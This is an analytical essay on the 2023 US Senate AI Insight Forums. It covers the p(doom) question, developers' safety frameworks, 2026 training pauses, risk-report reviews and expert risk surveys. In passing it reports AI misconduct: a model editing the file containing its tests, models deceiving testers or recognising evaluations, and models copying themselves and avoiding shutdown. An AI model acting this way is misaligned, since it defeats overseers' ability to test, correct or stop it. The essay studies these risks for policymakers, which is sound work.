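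OpenAI was still writing its own version, the Preparedness Framework. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) listed four dangers his team would track first: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act on their own. The team would also look for dangers nobody had thought of. Crossing a threshold would change how OpenAI secured, developed and released a model. Mądry wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements, which is close to what Senator Young asked for after the meeting.

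Neither man gave a worked example, so this one is invented. A company asks 100 untrained people to plan a harmless laboratory task using only the internet, and another 100 to plan the same task using its new model. It has decided beforehand to require stricter safeguards if the model at least doubles the success rate. Ten people succeed with the internet and 25 with the model, so the model has crossed the threshold. The company must now protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers before release. If it can't do that yet, it holds the model back and trains nothing more powerful.

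The result depends heavily on choices the company makes before the test, such as which task to use and how large an increase counts. It also depends on the number of people, because with only ten in each group, a difference between one success and two or three could easily be luck.

These tests are better suited to assessing the risk of misuse than the risk of loss of control, because a system might deceive its testers, as Bengio and Russell feared. Kaplan took that possibility seriously. Anthropic was training small, harmless models to be deceptive to learn how the tendency changes with size. It was also trying to understand what happens inside a model, so that people could one day check it as programmers check code. Kaplan called this "a very difficult problem", which is hard to reconcile with Casado's claim that recent advances had already solved it.

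Kaplan's most promising idea for training was to reward a system for how it works instead of for its results. In Cotra's example of a model that edits the file containing its tests, a trainer who judged each step would have a reason to penalize the edit. But people have to understand the steps, which becomes harder as systems grow more capable than their trainers. Kaplan hoped that other AI systems could help supervise.

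### What the biologists could and could not measure

Rocco Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing models for Anthropic and other developers since February 2023. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) explained that his staff asked the models several dozen questions about biological weapons, each at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time.

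Casagrande's team then tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times in all. These versions did significantly worse. He concluded that the same study would probably have found a low risk a year earlier, and that models "that could truly aid misuse" might exist a year later. If he was right, companies have to repeat their tests with every new model.

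Even an accurate answer from a model may give an attacker nothing they couldn't find with a search engine, as Zuckerberg had told Harris at the first forum. Casagrande described an experiment that the research organisation RAND ran with his company to test this. Teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were few teams. He also thought that people unused to the models might not have got the best out of them, in which case the experiment understated the danger.

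Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, wanted this kind of baseline. He wrote that he always asked testers how much of a model's information was already on the internet, and that to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison. Either he had not heard of RAND's experiment or he thought it was too small. Casagrande agreed that no large enough experiment existed, so in December 2023 neither biologist could tell senators how much AI added to the risk.

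Titus worried that rules that are too strict could delay medicines and better crops, and that rules that are too loose could let a danger grow unmeasured. He wanted economists, doctors and ethicists to help weigh these risks, and he wanted separate rules for chatbots and for specialised tools that design biological systems. He also supported better screening by companies that make DNA to order. Unlike model testing, this screening could stop an attacker whose model had passed every test.

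### Whether companies keep their own rules

A company that polices itself sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result, and loses money if it concludes that it should wait. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) pointed out that developers can align a system perfectly with a corporate goal, such as profit, and still harm society. Haven thought this had already happened with social media, which governments left largely unregulated.

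Kaplan hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems because they have all adopted similar policies. But a competitor with a weaker policy could release its model first, and customers would find it hard to tell whose tests were better. Kaplan also admitted a trade-off in Anthropic's strategy. The company builds the most capable models partly to study their dangers, but doing so may speed up the AI race. He described the voluntary policies as a prototype for later regulation.

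The record since then gives some support to both sides. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic called the risk "low" for its models of July 2026. The ratings are judgements in words about different models, so the change is only a rough sign that the risk had grown.

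METR published a review of the later rating in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

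This is a serious problem for Kaplan's plan, which works only if a company notices when a model becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly concedes this, listing among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The review of the report was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

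Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic had changed two since its previous risk report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule as it learns more, but a rule it can revise alone restrains it less than a law would. Anthropic has also reported against its own interest, telling investors in an amended securities filing of November 2026 that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

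Both companies paused some training in 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on 18 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models during that pause, then resumed frontier training without live internet access.

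*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported chief executive Dario Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and Amodei said the delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work, and that its existing models stayed available.

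This resembles the pause Kaplan had described, since Anthropic judged its safeguards too weak for the next model and waited. The pause also had a competitive drawback. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Extra time for security and alignment might still be worth more than that figure suggests.

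So commercial pressure has not made the promises worthless. But a six-week delay, with every current product still on sale, is a mild test of them, and senators cannot learn from it whether a company would give up its lead for a year.

Amodei had also promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR the same access as an employee, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR's October review, published a month later, suggests that it can still be blunt about Anthropic, though it has no power to stop anything.

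Amodei seems to accept that promises are not enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay, which include risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Haven had asked Congress for compulsory testing three years earlier, although she had other harms in mind.

### What the critics of present-day AI asked for

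The developers' frameworks deal with large-scale devastation. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* names the three threats that Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 assesses: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A program that wrongly refused thousands of people medical care would cross none of those thresholds. Mądry told senators that OpenAI was also working on bias, but outside the framework.

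Haven wanted Congress to begin with harms of that sort. Her examples included racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. She asked for laws that would:

- require testing, evaluation and reporting, including assessments of a system's effects before anybody uses it;
- make developers disclose where their training data comes from;
- protect people's data and civil rights, and keep a human available to step in;
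- preserve the option of not using AI, or of withdrawing a system that proves unsafe or ineffective;
- make developers consult the communities their systems affect, from design to retirement.

She argued that the same laws would help against future dangers. An agency that can take a discriminatory hiring program off the market has some of the powers and experience it would need to deal with a more dangerous system. This is plausible for AI that a company sells openly, but less so for a model that does harm inside the laboratory, before any customer or affected community knows it exists.

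Haven accepted that doomsday was a possible risk, but called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". This is too sweeping, because people can test whether a particular model helps with a weapon, even if nobody can disprove that some future AI will be catastrophic. Haven herself praised researchers for doing such tests. She also wrote that policymakers who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what the weapons do, but they had it because the United States had already destroyed two cities. If Congress waited for equally good evidence about AI, the evidence might come too late.

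Her criticism of alignment is stronger. A system that does exactly what its makers intend can still serve a bad purpose, and better engineering will not help anyone judge whether that purpose is just. Bengio similarly feared that a would-be dictator could use an obedient AI, so the concern is not limited to people who focus on present harms.

Renée Cummings (2023) called for a new kind of audit in *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*. She used "data trauma" to mean the lasting damage that surveillance and automated decisions can do, particularly to communities whose past mistreatment shaped the data. An ordinary audit might compare how often a program refuses loans to different groups. Hers would also examine how the refusals affect people's health and families, and would involve those people in the audit. She did not propose a particular bill or explain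 how an auditor would measure trauma, so senators would have had to turn her idea into a legal duty themselves.

In its *AI Insight Forum Statement*, Bell's organisation, Fidutam, objected to "digital sweatshops", where poorly paid people moderate content and sort data for AI companies. It also thought AGI was an increasingly plausible doomsday scenario, and consulted Tegmark's Future of Life Institute about it. Fidutam wanted more transparent systems, privacy protection, training that rewards human values, and risk criteria suited to each type of AI. It also wanted companies, government and civil society to develop AI together "without obtrusive secrecy", although the forum itself was a closed meeting.

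The public record does not show what Amanda Ballantyne asked for at the eighth forum, but the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* shows that she had submitted a statement to the second. Her union federation's later principles indicate its aims, though not what she said in 2023. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for workers to have a say in research, development and deployment, and to negotiate protections with employers through their unions. The federation also wants enforcement strong enough to make employers "think twice". These demands would apply to both warehouse scheduling programs and the most advanced models.

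### Whether present harms could grow into disasters

Fidutam expanded in writing on Bell's warning that present harms could "snowball". It argued that if injustice, exploitation and unaligned AI go unchecked, citizens and democracy could end up "in an existential state of collapse".

This could happen if false information makes people distrust elections and public bodies, and a distrusted government then handles the next crisis badly. It might fail to organise vaccinations in a pandemic, or to impose rules on a dangerous AI system. Each step is believable, but Fidutam gave no evidence of how often one leads to the next. The word "existential" is also too strong, since people can survive the collapse of their democracy and rebuild it.

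Fidutam also claimed that solving problems such as biased policing and mass surveillance would "invariably" support the development of aligned AI. "Sometimes" would be safer, because only some of the work overlaps. A method that shows why a model rates one defendant as riskier than another might also help detect deception, and a law that makes companies report failures could cover both. But a police department can fix a biased program by replacing its data or dropping it, without learning anything about how to control a system more capable than people.

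### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Fidutam also complained that rich and influential people who concentrate on long-term risks divert support from groups working on algorithmic injustice. Haven likewise warned that doomsday scenarios should not distract Congress. Yet Fidutam called the choice between near- and long-term risks "a false choice", because governments can deal with both. These views are compatible if attention is limited in practice but governments could divide it better.

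*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one part of the claim with three online experiments involving 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

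This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger automatically replaces worry about another. But reading a few headlines takes little time, and people can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. Senators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so giving more to one issue leaves less for others. To measure crowding out in Congress, a researcher would have to compare what senators and donors did with what they would have done if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

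The forums offer little support for the complaint, since only one of the nine was about doomsday. Industry's priorities may also have competed with present harms for attention. After the hosts published their roadmap in May 2024, the campaign group Accountable Tech criticized it as most concrete about those priorities and vague about inequality and elections. The group was objecting to the influence of big technology companies, not to people who fear extinction.

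A law can leave out present harms even if legislators care about them. In written *Testimony* (2026) for a public senate hearing that January, a witness criticised recent New York legislation on catastrophic risk as too narrow. According to the witness, it applied only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing power, and to disasters that kill more than 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It would not cover a cheap program that unfairly rejected job applicants. The witness wanted rules for catastrophes as well. The example shows a gap in one law, but it doesn't show that New York would have regulated hiring software if it had ignored catastrophes.

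The camps can also cooperate. In May 2026, 40 organisations, led by the AFL-CIO's technology institute and three others, urged Congress in a letter to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known groups campaigning about extinction, added its name after the letter had gone out. The group evidently did not regard protection for workers as a distraction, though signing a letter takes little effort and does not show how it would divide its money or what it would give up in negotiations over a bill.

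## Whether a probability was the right thing to ask for

A senator could have wanted Schumer's question to measure how dangerous experts think AI is, or to start an argument among them quickly. The question was better for starting an argument than for measuring opinion, which it did poorly because it left guests to decide what they were estimating and gave them thirty seconds to do it.

### How the same beliefs produce different figures

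Suppose two guests, Ana and Ben, agree about everything. Both of them think that:

- somebody has a 20 per cent chance of building AGI within ten years;
- if that happens and governments do nothing, people have a 40 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI;
- government action would cut that chance to 20 per cent, and governments are as likely to act as not;
- half of all losses of control would end in extinction.

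To keep the sums simple, assume that any catastrophe would follow AGI quickly. Their p(doom) then depends on how they understand the question.

| What "doom" is taken to mean | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, if somebody builds AGI and governments do nothing | 0.4 | 40% |
| Loss of control, if somebody builds AGI and governments may act | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 30% |
| Extinction, if somebody builds AGI and governments may act | 0.3 × 0.5 | 15% |
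| Extinction within ten years, whether or not AGI arrives | 0.15 × 0.2 | 3% |

If Ana has the first meaning in mind and Ben has the last, she says 40 per cent and he says 3 per cent. A senator would take her for a pessimist and him for an optimist.

Published figures differ in the same ways. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions figures from two AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent and gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams might well give a lower figure than Irving if he allowed for the chance that governments step in.

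Another problem with Dario Amodei's forecast is that it leaves no room for a mixed future in which AI cures diseases and also puts millions of people out of work. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that he was asked for his p(doom) on stage in September 2025 and replied, "I really hate that term." He gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well". Those add up to 100, but he probably meant them as a rough indication of his mood.

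The time span and the condition can matter even when everyone uses the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Its survey of May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. These are the median experts' answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

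| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest figure is 125 times the smallest, and both come from the same panel. Estimates also depend on which causes are counted. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause, against 10 per cent from AI. Casado remembered Schumer asking about any catastrophic event for humanity, so he may have been estimating a broader risk, with a higher true probability, than his neighbours were.

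### Thirty seconds each, in front of everyone

People who have just heard a number tend to shift their own estimate towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the first guest says 50 per cent, a second guest who had 5 in mind may say 10. Nobody has reported the order in which Schumer's guests spoke. Anchoring did not bring them to agreement, since their answers were far apart, but it could still have shifted some answers.

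Agreement on a probability would have proved little anyway. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing what people had written, including published polls. Experts who read the same polls, or listen to one another round a table, can also agree without having reached their views independently.

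The form of an answer can matter even more than the company in which it is given. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an earlier study in which researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts, which runs a large survey of AI researchers, doubts that this undermines its own results, because the effect has been seen only once and somebody who means 0.0001 per cent but wants a whole number would say 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair defence of the survey's median of 5 per cent, but it helps less with the guests who reportedly told Schumer "zero", since they might have said one in a thousand or one in a billion if he had asked for odds.

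The audience also puts pressure on people's answers. A company's employee has to think about how a high figure will sound to senators and customers, and somebody who has signed a letter about extinction would look odd giving a low one. A secret ballot would have removed most of that pressure.

Thirty seconds also left little time to give reasons. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview that he thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" and easier to rely on analysts who explain what might cause an outcome (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Schumer's guests had submitted written statements, but a senator would have had to match each number to the right five-page statement.

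### Eight weeks instead of thirty seconds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Everyone in the worried group was an expert in a relevant field. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

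The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Everyone used the same definition of an existential catastrophe: extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20. The sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so the gap did not come from misunderstanding. It did not come from doubts about the technology either, since both groups put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at around 90 per cent.

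The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the participants expected that learning whether METR had found this would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about when things might go wrong, which Schumer's question did not mention. But the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of bad outcomes, so the longer time span doesn't fully explain why the estimates were closer.

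The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the figures of 20 and 0.12 per cent do not show what experts in general believe. A large survey is better for that. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The invitation did not mention risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part so that those with strong views would not dominate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

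Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The medians were:

- 5 per cent for any such outcome from future AI;
- 5 per cent for the same outcome within 100 years;
- 10 per cent for such an outcome caused by people's inability to control AI.

A catastrophe from loss of control of AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind, because the second includes the first. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were assigned at random and should have given similar answers. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to picture, which is the bias Ng had warned senators about.

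The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. According to Kauk, the middle 90 per cent of answers to the first question ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. A newspaper could truthfully report either the mean or the median as the researchers' average.

Grace and colleagues had a better way of asking about p(hope). They asked researchers to assume that AI would reach a high level at some point, and to divide 100 per cent between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median was 10 per cent for extremely good outcomes and 5 per cent for extremely bad ones such as extinction, and 64 per cent of researchers thought both extremes were possible. Schumer's two questions left out the three outcomes in between.

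### Whether careful guesses are still only guesses

Some critics think no method can make these figures reliable. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She quotes Arvind Narayanan, a guest at the fourth forum, and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches about AI extinction better than anyone else's.

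Past accuracy doesn't tell us whom to believe, either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median 0.38 per cent chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 per cent. Three years later, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the shorter-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well. Karger says that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

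Shendruk is right that a p(doom) is weak evidence about the future, but it is better evidence about what the person who gives it believes. A senator who is told that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction can see from the 2023 survey that this is false, even if the researchers are poor forecasters. Knowing what researchers believe also seems close to what Schumer needed, since he was choosing whose advice to take seriously.

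### A Harvard audience with a median of 50 per cent

A median also depends on who answers the survey. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of MIRI, the institute that Bourgon runs. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after the talk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the first of the 2023 survey's extinction questions but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

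Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60 per cent band, about ten times the researchers' 5 per cent. The added condition probably raised it, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. People who attend an evening talk with that title are also likely to be worried already.

Afterwards the median was in the 60–80 per cent band, an apparent rise of 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. The bands were so wide that a few people crossing a boundary could move the median that far. Among people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

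The median p(doom) among Schumer's seventeen guests would also have depended on whom the hosts invited. Replacing three or four guests could have changed it completely.

### Russell's objection that doom is a decision

Russell, who called doom a decision problem, had a different objection to Schumer's question. "We're not just trying to predict the weather here," he told Miller. A driver heading toward a wall might say she has a tiny chance of hitting it because she intends to brake. Her estimate assumes that she will brake, so it isn't a reason not to.

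A low p(doom) can mislead a senator in the same way. A guest who expects Congress to pass strict laws may give a low figure, and Congress may then decide it doesn't need them. In the eight-week project, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk.

The usual reply is that decisions depend on probabilities too. A senator who votes to license AI companies must believe that licensing will reduce some risk by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, even if she never puts a number on it. AI Impacts argues more generally that choosing to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future.

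I think both points can be accepted if the question asks for two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't. A senator needs to know the difference between them. Ana thought the chance of losing control after AGI was 40 per cent if governments did nothing and 20 per cent if they acted. Suppose another guest, Carl, thinks it is 30 per cent either way. If governments are as likely to act as not, Ana and Carl will both give 30 per cent as their overall figure, but Ana has a strong reason to want a law and Carl has none.

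One can also ask researchers which policy they favour instead of asking for a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A legislator can use this result more easily than a p(doom), but it doesn't show what the researchers fear. Extinction, unemployment and cyberattacks would each call for a different law.

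### When the exact figure stops mattering

Bourgon's view that a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette are all unacceptable odds can be written as a rule. A measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the measure would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits of AI that it delays. The threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

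p = C ÷ (r × L)

In an invented example, the loss of humanity counts as a harm of 100 and the burden of compulsory safety tests as 0.1. If the tests remove a tenth of the risk, they are worthwhile when p is above 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 1 per cent. Bourgon's three odds and the researchers' median of 5 per cent are all far above that. People who disagree about whether the risk is 17 or 50 per cent should still vote the same way.

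Suppose a worldwide halt to advanced AI would cause a loss of 10, on a scale where catastrophe is a loss of 100, and would remove half of the risk. The halt is then justified only if the probability of catastrophe is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 20 per cent. A risk equal to the chance of flipping two heads in a row (25 per cent) would justify it, but a risk equal to that of Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) would not. So Bourgon's argument works well for measures with small downsides and less well for the drastic one he most wanted, an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI.

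He could answer that 100 is far too low, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If the loss is 10,000, the thresholds fall to 0.01 per cent for the tests and 0.2 per cent for the halt. Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent would then justify testing. But a large enough loss can make almost any probability, including Ng's illustrative 1 in 10 million, seem to justify almost any measure. Anyone who argues this way therefore has to defend the size of the loss as carefully as the probability.

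Some sceptics in the eight-week project reached a similar conclusion without a formula. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were "too damn high". The exact figure matters most to people who are close to a threshold or considering something very expensive.

### The case for the question as an icebreaker

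With two hours and seventeen guests, Schumer could not have run anything like the eight-week project. That project barely changed anyone's mind, so he could not expect to produce agreement in two hours. A more realistic aim was to find out where people disagreed, and his question did this quickly. If the guests kept to their time, senators heard answers from zero to double digits in less than nine minutes.

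Karger thinks policy debates need this sort of opening. He has noticed that people in congressional hearings on AI often assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. Once somebody gives a number, others can say that they are much more or much less worried, and explain why. Without a number, two people can talk about "serious risks" without realizing that one means 1 per cent and the other means 50 per cent.

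Schumer's follow-up questions about AGI were sensible too, but he doesn't seem to have asked what each guest had counted as doom. Asking would have taken a few more minutes, and without the answers the senators could not tell a real disagreement from one like Ana and Ben's.

### A better way to ask

The hosts already wanted written statements before the meeting, so they could have asked for a few probabilities at the same time. Staff could then have shown everyone the spread of answers without names, and the guests could have used their thirty seconds to give reasons. The wording below would get the same answers from Ana and Ben.

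*AGI here means AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. You may answer in percentages or as "1 in X".*

1. *How likely is it that somebody builds AGI by the end of 2035?*
2. *Suppose that somebody does, and that Congress passes no new law on AI. Divide 100 per cent between these outcomes for 2050: AI has caused human extinction; people are alive but have permanently lost the ability to correct or stop AI systems; people are in control and most are much better off; anything else.*
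3. *Which one law would you most like Congress to pass, and how would your answers to question 2 change if it did?*
4. *What could happen in the next two years that would change your answers most?*

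## Whether the guest list and the closed doors shaped the answers

The senators picked the guests and closed the forums to reporters, which could have affected the answers however well the question was worded. Critics objected to both decisions before the first forum. After the eighth, Stuart Russell suggested that financial interests explained the lowest answers to the p(doom) question.

### Who sat at the table

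About 60 per cent of the 22 guests at the first forum, or roughly 13, were public figures from well-known technology companies, according to Miller. The day before the meeting, Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that many of these executives had publicly welcomed regulation while their lobbyists worked against it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, called the gathering "the room you pull together when your staffers want pictures" with AI celebrities.

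The guests at the next five forums were more mixed. After six forums the hosts had heard from 108 guests: 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks), and 14 from universities. If 13 of the 44 came to the first forum, industry supplied about 31 of the other 86 guests, or 36 per cent. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first but glad about the later ones. However, far fewer senators attended the later forums, and only eleven besides the hosts came to any part of the two meetings on 8 November.

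Miller's lists of names and employers give these totals for the last three forums. "Business" covers companies, investors, consultancies and trade associations.

| Forum | Business | Unions | Universities | Think tanks, research and campaign groups | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: transparency and copyright | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 8: risk and doomsday scenarios | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
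| 9: national security | 11 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

Business supplied 28 of these 57 guests, or 49 per cent. Miller called the ninth forum perhaps the least balanced, with two civil liberties groups and one union in a room full of technology and defence companies. But business guests did not all want the same thing. Those at the seventh forum included Sony Music and an association of news publishers, which had reasons to want limits on what AI companies may copy.

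People from business made up 41 per cent of the guests at the eighth forum, close to the average for the first six. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a guest there, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmakers did not.

The four hosts said in their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that they wanted each forum to include developers and users of AI from both new and established companies, suppliers of hardware and software, and people from universities and civil society. These aims explain why an investor or a professor was invited, but not why the hosts picked one investor or professor over another. Since Schumer wanted people who disagreed, he probably chose some guests, such as Bengio and Russell, for views they had already made public.

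### Russell's claim about the answers of zero

Russell told Miller that the answers of zero "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest", meaning people who work for AI companies or invest in them. He found it disappointing "how much people's interests dictate their beliefs". He was also a little surprised that senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to a discussion of it.

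Read literally, Russell's claim means that nearly everyone who said zero had a financial interest and that nearly everyone with a financial interest said zero. The second part is hard to believe, because Jared Kaplan and Aleksander Mądry worked for the two leading AI developers in the room and had both submitted statements that treated catastrophic risk as serious. If they told Schumer "zero", they contradicted what they had just written. Russell more likely meant only that the people who said zero had money at stake.

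Even if he was right about that, the guests' beliefs may have come before their financial interests. Someone who thinks AI is safe is more willing to invest in it, and someone who thinks it could kill everyone is more likely to work for an institute like Malo Bourgon's. Some guests may also have held one belief and stated another because investors or colleagues might hear about it. Even an outsider who knew every guest's answer and employer couldn't tell these explanations apart.

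A belief can lead to a financial interest. By Kaplan's account, he and the other founders started Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and starting it gave him a stake in the industry.

### Ng's claim about the rewards of fear

Andrew Ng made the opposite accusation in his written statement, naming three groups that gain from alarm. Large companies can use it to obtain licensing and reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them, especially against open-source software. Non-profits can raise money to fight "the phantoms they conjured". Individuals gain attention and speaking fees. Ng accepted that some people were sincere.

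Casado also said that one of the most dangerous risks for Americans was regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. He expected "incumbent behemoths" to exploit licensing at the expense of startups. Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, told Miller after the sixth forum that some people had used fear of future risks to attack open-source AI, possibly out of self-interest.

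These critics had interests of their own. Ng and Casado invest in young companies, which would find new rules harder to afford, and Mozilla is known for open-source software.

Together, Russell's and Ng's arguments can explain an AI executive's answer by self-interest whether he is worried (he wants to keep out competitors) or calm (he wants to sell his product). Self-interest therefore doesn't help a senator decide whom to believe.

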